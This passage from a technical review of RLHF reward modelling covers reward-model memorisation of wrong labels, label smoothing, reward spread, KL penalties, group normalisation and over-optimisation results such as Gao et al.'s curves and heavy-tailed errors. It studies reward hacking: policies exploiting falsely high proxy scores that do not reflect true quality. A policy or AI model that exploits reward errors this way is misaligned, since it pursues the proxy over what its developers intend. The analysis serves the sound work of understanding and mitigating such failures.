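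Whether a reward model memorises wrong labels depends heavily on how many passes it makes over the data. A large language model that sees each comparison once may never fit every label, because it doesn't train again on the ones it got wrong. With repeated passes, even fairly large networks can fit these labels too. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs.

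Memorisation is more likely in small reward networks that developers train to convergence on all stored labels. These are common in simulated robotics, where developers train the reward model again after each new batch of labels. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 weights, while the label budget was 2,000 comparisons. Each of the 50 training rounds made five passes over the stored comparisons, so the network could train on the oldest ones up to 250 times. This doesn't prove that the network memorised them, since the number of weights is only a rough guide to what a non-linear model can fit.

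### Outputs with a single label

A dataset with many labels overall can still have almost none for some outputs. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this problem with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so option 1 beats either of the others with probability σ(1), or about 73%. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between options 1 and 2, but only one between options 1 and 3.

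The thousand comparisons typically put the estimated gap between options 1 and 2 within about 0.07 of its true value of 1. The single comparison involving option 3 favours it with probability 0.27. When it does, no other label contradicts it, so the fitted gap goes to infinity. A policy that maximises the learned reward then always chooses option 3 and earns 0 instead of 1.

If the single label is right, the fitted gap is also infinite, but it favours option 1, so the policy makes the best choice. The reward model still assigns probability 1 to an outcome that 27% of fresh labels would contradict, so its expected loss on fresh labels is infinite. The model memorises the label whether it is right or wrong, but this harms the policy only when the label is wrong.

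Zhu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward model's expected loss exceeds that of the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof relies on several conditions:

- The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Each comparison involves options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and options 1 and 2 otherwise.
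- The reward model has a separate, unbounded score for each option.
- Training minimises the loss completely.

Under these conditions, there is a probability of at least 0.36 that the data contain exactly one comparison of options 1 and 3, and a probability of at least 0.26 that its label is wrong. Both therefore happen with a probability of more than 0.09. By a corollary, with the same probability, a policy that maximises the learned reward with no KL penalty falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 1.

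The second condition is essential because it makes option 3 rarer as the budget grows. If option 3 always appeared in one comparison in a thousand, a budget of a million comparisons would include it about a thousand times, and the fitted scores would converge to the true ones as the budget grew. More labels cause this kind of harm only if they keep adding outputs that each have very few labels.

A worse output can easily win by mistake when a developer spends the budget on new outputs. Suppose that m options are each worth 0 and each is compared once with option 1, which the annotator correctly prefers with probability 0.73. The chance that at least one of the m options wins by mistake is 1 − 0.73^m, which is 27% for one option, 79% for five and 96% for ten. If the annotator instead errs on a fraction e of such pairs, the chance is 1 − (1 − e)^m. With an error rate of 10%, there is at least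 one false winner 41% of the time with five options and 90% of the time with 22. Adding options doesn't make each label less reliable, but the policy is optimised towards the highest score, and a single false winner can have that score.

Early stopping gives some protection here as well. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, the score gap between any two options is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). If option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of their 1,000 comparisons but loses its only comparison with option 3, the net wins are 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3, so option 1 is still clearly ahead.

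Further training removes this protection. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the first pass over the data brings the score gap between options 1 and 2 close to 1, while option 3 stays about halfway between them. Option 3's one label then raises its score slightly in each pass, and it overtakes option 1 after roughly 60 passes. A developer who trains to convergence would therefore see a problem that doesn't appear in the first one or two passes.

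Repeat labels help if their errors are independent. Eleven labels on the rare pair reduce the chance that the majority favours option 3 from 27% to about 5%, and a mix of wins and losses keeps the fitted gap finite. But an automatic annotator may give the same wrong answer all eleven times. The fitted gap is then still infinite, and the false winner overtakes after only five or six passes because the pair has eleven times as much weight in training.

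Shared features help too if the reward model is a neural network. If option 3 is a summary similar to hundreds of others that the annotator has rated poorly, those labels keep its score low, and one contrary label has little effect. An output with unusual features gets less of this help, and a policy may discover such outputs while searching for high scores.

Bounding the scores has a more modest effect. If every score must lie between −B and B, no gap can exceed 2B and the expected loss stays finite, but a fully trained model still gives option 3 the highest score. The bound matters most when combined with a KL penalty, which can keep the policy from acting strongly on a moderate gap, or with pessimism. A pessimistic reward model subtracts a margin from each score, with larger margins for options that have fewer comparisons. It needs the bound because no finite margin can correct an infinite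 score. According to Zhu and colleagues, a policy trained on pessimistic scores approaches the best policy as labels accumulate if the scores are bounded and the best option keeps appearing in at least a constant share of comparisons.

### Smoothing the labels during training

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy, called iterative data smoothing, that works with ordinary neural networks and does not require an estimate of uncertainty. It changes the labels as well as the model:

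1. Start with hard labels, 1 if the annotator preferred output A and 0 if it preferred output B.
2. Update the reward model on the current labels, with step size α.
3. For each training pair, compute the updated model's probability that A beats B.
4. Replace the label with (1 − β) × old label + β × that probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in each epoch.

For the one comparison wrongly labelled in favour of option 3, the model starts with a probability of 0.5 that option 3 is better, because all scores start out equal. One comparison among a thousand barely changes that probability. With β = 0.7, the value used in the tests on language models, the label falls from 1 to 0.65 after one epoch, about 0.55 after two and 0.51 after three. By then, training on the label hardly pushes the model towards option 3.

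The common pair behaves differently because the model learns it quickly. Once the model predicts that option 1 beats option 2 about 73% of the time, the labels for option 1's wins fall from 1 towards 0.73, and the labels for its losses rise from 0 towards 0.73. Their average doesn't change, so the gap between the options remains. The labels must therefore change more slowly than the scores of common pairs and faster than the scores of rare ones. In the simple setting with separate scores, a pair's score changes at a rate of about α times its share of the comparisons, and β has to lie well between the rates for common and rare pairs.

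Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the two updates, the scores and the label stop changing only when both options have the same score and the label is 0.5. Very long training would therefore erase even what the model had learned from a thousand comparisons. But their equations use one smoothed label for both wins and losses. If each comparison keeps its own label, as in the steps above, both updates stop as soon as the labels match the model's predictions, whatever the scores are. In both cases, the benefit comes from the relative speed of the two updates, and the method resembles early stopping that takes effect sooner for rare pairs.

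The experiments are encouraging but narrow. One test used 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons. Ordinary training overfitted, and so did the pessimistic method, which had no bound on the scores in this test. With smoothing, the loss fell until it converged. The test used only one random seed, though the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

In the larger test, Zhu and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of dialogue responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. For each method, they then trained a policy using the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. The gold reward began to decline within a few thousand steps of policy training when the reward model had ordinary training, but kept growing when it was trained with smoothing. On a second dataset, of summaries, the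 test accuracy of ordinary training dropped less sharply, but the policies still differed considerably in gold reward. Accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore fail to reveal differences between reward models that matter once a policy is optimised for high scores.

The label errors in this test were all random by design. If an annotator consistently overrates long answers, smoothing cannot correct the error, because the model learns the pattern from many pairs and its predictions then agree with the labels. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures they study to variance in the preference data, and acknowledge that bias may also contribute. Smoothing also weakens rare labels whether they are right or wrong. If a new kind of output really is the best one available, its first few correct labels will fade as quickly as wrong ones.

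### Labels bunched on good behaviour

Thin coverage can also result from the policy's own progress. McKinney and colleagues studied this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the reward model and the policy in turns. A program labelled 2,000 comparisons of short movement sequences, choosing each preference at random with probabilities computed from the true reward by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the labels contained random errors but no systematic ones.

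The researchers varied how long the policy trained while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million simulator steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With 50 rounds of about 40 comparisons each, the policy trained for between 20,000 and 160,000 steps per round. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times, froze each resulting reward model, and used it to train five new policies from scratch.

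More training improved the original policy, but new policies trained with the resulting frozen reward model got a lower true return after 8 million steps of that training than after 1 million. Testing only the original policy would have suggested that the reward model had improved.

The stored comparisons suggest why. With 1 million steps, they covered the range from poor to good running fairly evenly. With 8 million, the policy improved so much between batches that most comparisons showed sequences with high true reward. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfitted to these sequences and had too few labels on the transition from poor to good running. The original policy no longer needed guidance through that transition, but a new policy does because it starts with random movements.

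This experiment shows that the same number of labels can be less useful if they cover a narrower range of behaviour. It does not show that adding labels does harm, because the number of labels never changed. The researchers also did not test their hypothesis directly, for example by adding labels on poor running to the 8-million-step data. In a small grid world, more policy training also moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by a standard distance, but new policies did not perform noticeably worse.

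McKinney and colleagues used a second grid world to examine the learned scores directly. A wall with a narrow gap divided it into an inside and an outside half, and the reward was for staying inside. The original policies rarely went outside, so the comparisons contained little information about that half, and single reward networks sometimes gave a few outside states very high scores. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, the falsely high scores shrank and every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging barely affected the original policies. The researchers caution that these tasks are simple and that the same measures may not help at a larger scale.

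## How the spread of rewards affects policy training

An annotator's error affects the policy only by changing reward scores, and the size of that effect depends on how far apart the other scores are. Reward spread, the variance of the reward scores over one policy's outputs, influences how fast the policy learns and how far it moves from its starting point.

### Why close scores slow training

Suppose a policy writes three summaries equally often and the reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Even if the ranking is perfect, switching entirely to the best summary would raise the average score by only 0.01. The objective is nearly flat, so the gradient used to train the policy is close to zero.

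Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on a reward, make outputs that score above the policy's current average more likely. In the simplest case the policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each output, and an output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Without a KL penalty, the logit of output y changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

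where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its score and V the policy's average score. The average score rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squares of these terms, which can't exceed the reward spread.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models that write one token at a time. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. The time needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by a given amount is then at least

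C / (reward spread)^(1/3)

where the spread is the average over training prompts under the starting policy. The factor C depends on the size of the increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum output length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The bound covers the true reward as well as the proxy, because a flat objective keeps the weights from moving much in any direction. A small initial gradient would not prove this by itself, since the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that low spread also makes the higher derivatives small, which rules out such growth.

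The cube root makes the guarantee weak, since a spread 1,000 times smaller raises the minimum time only tenfold. High spread doesn't ensure fast training, and the bound implies that accuracy alone doesn't either. For policies with a separate logit for each output, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises it quickly because it places one good output far above the rest.

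Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, as the policy. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and supplied the labels. The researchers trained five reward models on comparisons drawn from two sources, the starting policy's own outputs and an existing dataset. The share of prompts that used the policy's outputs ranged from 0% to 100% across the five models. For a sixth model, the researchers squeezed ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. On a common scale, the reward spread was 0.314 for the model with a 0% share, 0.630 for the model with a 100% share and 0.111 for the sixth model.

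After one epoch of policy training, the correlation between reward spread and the rise in true reward was 0.83 across the six models. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs and 0.94 for a measure that averaged spread and accuracy. The squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training directly on ArmoRM, whose spread was 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

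Six models is a small sample, and the five trained ones rank in the same order by spread as by accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The evidence that distinguishes the effect of spread from that of accuracy therefore comes mainly from the squeezed model. In a further experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest spread for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. Because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a larger rise in true reward.

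*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar pattern. It trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. The spread of rewards does not clearly explain this, because the most successful reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. The evaluation is also uncertain, because the independent models that judged the policies were right only 70–78% of the time. All the results come from one dataset and one type of reward model.

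None of these experiments varied the number of labels, but they suggest that more labels can speed up learning even if the ranking stays the same, because a well-regularised reward model can then spread its scores out.

### How far the policy moves

Reward spread also determines the policy that training ends with under a KL penalty with coefficient λ. As in the forum post example, the ideal policy reweights outputs by e^(r/λ). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

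*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that as 1/λ increases, the ideal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy grows at a rate of 1/λ times the reward spread under the ideal policy itself. If the scores follow a normal distribution over the starting policy's outputs, the reweighting raises their mean by spread/λ and leaves the spread unchanged. Adding up the growth then gives

KL divergence = spread / (2λ²)

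In the earlier calculation with repeat labels, going from 1 label per output to 64 raised the reward spread from 0.41 to 1.44. At λ = 0.5, that increase moves the ideal policy from 0.8 to 2.9 nats away from the starting policy, even though the developer has changed no settings. Keeping the distance at 0.8 nats would require raising λ to about 0.94.

The cause of the rise in spread determines whether the extra distance is worthwhile. With normal distributions, the true reward rises by its covariance with the score, divided by λ. The table applies this formula to the repeat-label calculation and to the unpenalised linear reward model with 1,000 features and a noise variance of 1. In both cases, the true reward has a variance of 1 across the starting policy's outputs.

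| Reward model | Reward spread | KL divergence at λ = 0.5, in nats | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 label per output | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 64 labels per output | 1.44 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Linear model, 200 ratings | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Linear model, 900 ratings | 10.0 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Linear model, 5,000 ratings | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

At this value of λ, the rise in proxy reward happens to equal the KL divergence. Two thirds of the proxy gain is real with either one label per output or 64, but the gap between the proxy gain and the true gain grows from 0.3 to 1.0 as labels increase, because the annotator's fixed errors scale up along with the signal. With 900 ratings, the linear model has memorised noise, and its policy reaches a KL divergence of 20 nats for a smaller gain than the policy from 5,000 ratings achieves at 2.5 nats.

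If the developer instead adjusts λ so that every policy moves the same distance, the rise in true reward is proportional to the correlation between score and true reward, and the spread no longer matters. At a distance of 0.8 nats, true reward rises by 0.5 with one label per output, by 1.0 with 64 labels per output, and by 0.4 for the linear model with 900 ratings.

Random flips have the opposite effect. At a flip rate of e, small gaps between scores are multiplied by 1 − 2e, which changes the ideal policy in the same way as dividing λ by 1 − 2e. An annotator that flips a quarter of its answers at random therefore doubles the effective penalty. A developer who replaces it with a more consistent annotator will get a policy that moves further, even if the new annotator has worse systematic errors.

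Real scores may not follow a normal distribution. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) covers sub-Gaussian scores, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. It proves that the best value of the penalised objective exceeds the starting policy's average score by at most σ²/(2λ), where σ² is at least as large as the spread. Normal scores reach this limit. When only a few outputs are likely, the formula for KL divergence can greatly overestimate it, because the spread shrinks as the policy settles on one of them. For the two forum summaries with a score gap of 0.41, the formula correctly gives 0.02 nats at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.2 it gives 0.51 nats, while the true value is 0.33.

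Actual training may also stop well short of the ideal policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by approximating the ideal policy directly, reweighting 8,192 sampled responses for each prompt. In the table, the true reward keeps rising however small λ becomes, because the relation between score and true reward is the same for every output. Reward models are often less reliable on outputs unlike those the annotator labelled, and when they are, the true reward can fall at high KL divergence.

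Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so their spread does not affect it and N alone determines the KL divergence. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, so their squeezed model would do as well there as ArmoRM.

### Normalising scores within a group

Some training methods rescale the scores for each prompt. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the policy generates a group of outputs for a prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every score by ten therefore doesn't change the rescaled scores.

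Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes much of the link between their spread and how far the policy moves. If the KL penalty is separate from the normalised scores, the division has the same effect as multiplying λ by the standard deviation. For normally distributed scores and large groups, the ideal policy's KL divergence becomes 1/(2λ²) on every prompt, or 2 nats at λ = 0.5. The reward models with 1 and 64 labels per output would then move the policy equally far. The true reward would rise by 0.9 with 1 label and by 1.6 with 64, only because the extra labels make the scores more accurate.

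Normalisation also limits the effect of a single output that wrongly gets the highest score. If seven outputs in a group of eight have the same score and the eighth scores higher, the eighth's normalised score is 2.65 whether it is ahead by 1 point or by 1,000. Training still reinforces that output more strongly than any other in its group each time it appears.

The drawback is that normalisation amplifies small reward model errors when all the outputs in a group are equally good. Suppose four such outputs get scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 because of these errors. Normalised, the scores become 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same values that scores of 0, 1, −1 and 0 would produce. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 means the higher-scoring output is preferred with a probability of only 50.25%, but after normalisation it affects the policy update as much as a gap of 1 would.

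If half the groups have real differences with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half have only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noisy half contributes about 1% of the total squared scores before normalisation and 50% after it. This noise may average out over many prompts, though training would be slower and less predictable. A slight but consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, doesn't average out, and normalisation can turn it into a full-strength incentive on every prompt where nothing else distinguishes the outputs. Such prompts probably become more common late in training, once the policy answers most prompts well.

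Razin and colleagues also warn that multiplying all rewards by a constant amplifies noise in the gradient estimate. When reward spread is low, the expected gradient is small, so noise can dominate an estimate based on a few sampled outputs. In preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards did not change their results. They suggest it might work better with more sampled outputs per prompt, which would make the gradient estimates more precise.

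### Which errors move the policy

Two reward models with the same spread and the same number of errors can train very different policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify errors by how they affect the true reward during policy-gradient training. They analyze a single prompt with exact gradients and a simplified policy whose logits are weighted sums of output features. In the main case, the outputs share no features, so each logit changes in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − V).

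According to this rule, an error that gives an output a score below the policy's average usually does little harm, unless the output deserved the highest score. Training makes any output that scores below average less likely, whether its score is slightly or extremely low, so an annotator that confuses two poor summaries has little effect.

Errors on outputs that the starting policy rarely writes also have little effect, because the rate of change is proportional to the output's probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy stays close to the one trained on the true reward if the mis-scored outputs are rare enough at the start. But the required rarity grows exponentially with training time, so the proof offers little reassurance about long runs.

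A rare false winner can dominate the ideal policy. Suppose that an output has a starting probability of one in a million and a score 10 points above all the others. At λ = 0.5, the ideal policy produces it more than 99% of the time. A training run that samples 100,000 outputs for that prompt has only about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once if its probability doesn't change. The error is harmless as long as training doesn't find the output, but longer training or methods that encourage exploration make finding it more likely.

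Errors can even help if they steer the policy away from mediocre outputs. In one simulation, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best output, 91% for the mediocre one and 8% for the rest. The average reward is 0.66, so the best and mediocre outputs are both above average. But the mediocre output's logit grows about 38 times as fast because the policy writes it far more often. The best output's probability therefore falls at first, even though training uses the correct reward.

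The reward spread shrinks as the poor outputs disappear. It falls from 0.24 at the start to 0.0004 once the policy writes the mediocre output 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, and training then stalls. If the reward model had mistakenly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy would have moved directly towards the best one. This error speeds up learning even though it lowers the initial spread to 0.04. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, attributing the delay to a collapse in spread during training rather than to low spread at the beginning.

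The theorem compares the two training times as the best output's starting probability p approaches zero. Training time grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the correct reward, and no faster than 1/p with the helpful error. The difference can become arbitrarily large, but the ratio between these bounds grows slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when p is one in a million, although the actual delay may be longer than the bounds guarantee.

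The benefit also depends on how outputs share features. If the best output closely resembles the mediocre one, rewarding the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely, and may be necessary for reaching it. If their features point in opposite directions, rewarding the mediocre output makes the delay worse. A developer can't count on an annotator's mistakes being helpful.

The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful. Training can permanently favour a poor output that scores higher than the best one. But a poor output needs only an above-average score to slow training if the starting policy writes it much more often than the best output. Moderately overrating a common weakness may therefore delay progress more than a large error on something the policy almost never writes.

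To test whether these distinctions help in choosing a reward model, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores a misranking if every output that should have ranked lower gets a score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the rise in true reward better, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help.

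A second experiment tested partial credit by using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, while the other gave one point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In some of these cases, however, partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the starting model was about equally likely to meet either constraint, both rewards tended to work well. GRPO's normalisation of scores within each group evidently doesn't prevent a policy from stalling on mediocre outputs.

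### Overestimated action values

Researchers who train simulated robots often use a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards the target

r̂(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r̂ is the learned reward, s′ the next state, a′ the policy's next action and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates.

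This procedure can accumulate small errors in the reward model. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions, and the reward model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action with the highest score is overrated by about 0.15 on average. A policy that always picks it gains this false reward at every step, which adds up to about 15 when discounted with γ = 0.99. Errors in estimating Q can add to this. TD3, a common algorithm, reduces overestimation from errors in Q by training two value functions and using the lower estimate in the target. It doesn't remove errors in the learned reward, because both value functions train on the same learned rewards.

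Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, measured the combined effect on Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, with a budget of 100 labels. They compared the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted true reward that the current policy earned. Their method, STAR, overestimated the value by 7%, compared with 32% for SURF and 25% for MRN, two earlier methods.

STAR changes both stages of training. For the reward model, it replaces hard labels of 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. This keeps the fitted reward gap for a single comparison finite, with the same limit that random label flips at a rate of ε would impose (4.6 at ε = 0.01). For the policy, it adds a cautious value function, which learns only from actions in the stored data, and penalises the policy for departing from the actions that function favours.

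On Cheetah Run, the full method reached a return of 713.5. The return fell to 609.2 without the softened labels, 579.7 without the policy penalty and 491.5 without either. On a window-opening task, the same removals reduced the success rate from 65% to 50%, 41% and 10%, respectively. Both changes contributed, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from less overestimation.

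The overestimation percentages combine errors in the learned reward with errors in the value function. They also depend on the scale of the learned rewards, because preference labels do not tie scores to the units of the true reward. The labels came from a program that made no mistakes, so annotator errors did not cause this overestimation. Wrong labels could add to it by creating more falsely high scores that policy training can exploit.

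Overestimation may also explain some return variance. Which actions a reward model overrates depends partly on the sample of labels and the random seed, so repeated runs can produce different behaviour. Bai and colleagues did not measure how return variance relates to overestimation, and their standard deviations are inconclusive. On four maze tasks with a fixed set of human labels, the standard deviations ranged from 10 to 17 points for STAR and from 4 to 10 for PT, an earlier method. On a hopping task, the standard deviation was 5 for STAR and 21 for DTR, another earlier method. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because the results for PT and DTR appear to come from other papers.

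In the tests with error-free labels, every method improved on a walking task as the number of labels rose from 100 to 1,000. A smaller ε also tended to work best on tasks with more labels, which Bai and colleagues interpret as a sign that overfitting in the reward model becomes less severe. More labels would not reduce systematic annotator errors in the same way.

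## Over-optimisation when the label budget grows

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They varied the number of labels and found that more labels led to better results. Their labels contained no annotator errors, though, so the finding may not hold for automatic annotators.

### Gold scores that rise and then fall

The gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses from a language model. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a common policy-gradient algorithm), and tracked the policy's gold score.

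Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The rise in gold score, R, closely followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes the gains shrink sooner. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains disappear at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then used it to predict the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

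One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Single prompts therefore don't always follow the average curve. The gold model also seems wrong to score the pothole above the sponge, which is the usual answer, but the experiment can't count this as an error because it treats the gold score as the truth.

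Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, and larger proxies generally improved faster. The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clear pattern for the amount of data.

They also checked whether the small datasets gave the proxy too little training. A reward model that has learned nothing has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out data to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. The extra passes didn't change the gold score, while the extra comparisons improved it substantially, so the benefit came from the new comparisons and not from the additional training steps.

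These results don't measure the effect of wrong labels, because the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues had tried sampling labels from the gold model's preference probabilities, but the results were noisier. They acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people want would be another source of over-optimisation, which their set-up doesn't capture.

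Their formula also suggests that collecting labels in rounds would help. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each step. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k higher than without the rounds. Gao and colleagues calculated this but did not test it.

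### Choosing the highest of several noisy scores

A proxy can promise more than it delivers even if the true reward never falls. Outputs with high scores tend to be both better than average and luckier than average, so selecting them also selects for error. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. If the score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

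expected true reward at score s = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

In the earlier Gaussian model of an annotator, true reward has variance 1, the fixed errors have variance b² = 0.5, and the score s is already shrunk to account for random noise. The expected true reward given s is therefore s/(1 + b²), or two thirds of the score, however many labels the developer collects.

With best-of-16, the highest of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.77 by the standard deviation of the scores gives the gain in proxy reward, and two thirds of that gain is real. The last column of the table shows the gap for a developer who uses the averages without shrinking them.

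| Labels per output | Proxy gain | True gain | Gap | Gap without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With shrinkage, both the true gain and the gap nearly double as the number of labels per output rises from 1 to 64. Both also grew with the number of labels for the KL-penalised policy earlier. A developer who watched only the gap would conclude that the extra labels had made the reward model easier to exploit. Without shrinkage, the same labels reduce the gap from 3.39 to 0.79. The true gain is the same with or without shrinkage, because shrinkage doesn't change the order of the scores. The size of the gap is therefore not a reliable measure of whether more labels have helped.

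In this model, the expected true reward is a fixed positive fraction of the score, so choosing a higher-scoring output never lowers the true reward on average, however large N becomes. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that selection on this kind of noise can't fully explain their falling curves. They associate this selection effect with α, which describes how steeply the gold score rises at first, and attribute most of β to something else.

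### What makes the true reward fall

Very large errors are one possible cause. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is not. Suppose that the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and that, independently, a fraction 1/t³ of outputs have an error above t. One output in a million has an error above 100, while a true reward near 100 essentially never occurs. Almost every output that scores above 100 therefore does so because of error, and its true reward is ordinary. Kwa and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the average true reward of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises.

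A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. In the same example, a policy could raise the probability of outputs with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead raised the probability of outputs with errors above a million to one in 100,000, the average proxy reward would rise by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The true reward would not change in either case. Ordinary training might not find such a policy, but the penalty does little to steer training away from one.

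The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not appear to have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model from 2023, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its outputs would be 13 nats from the starting policy, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

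Errors don't need heavy tails to cause a temporary fall. Suppose that the true reward again follows a standard normal distribution, but that one output in 1,000 has a feature that is unrelated to quality and adds 10 points to its score. All other scores are exact.

| Samples N | True gain without the feature | True gain with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 |
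| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.50 |

With 16 samples, the feature rarely occurs and does almost no harm. With 1,000, at least one sample usually has it and wins regardless of its quality. With 10,000, about ten samples have it and the best of them wins, so the true gain has begun to recover.

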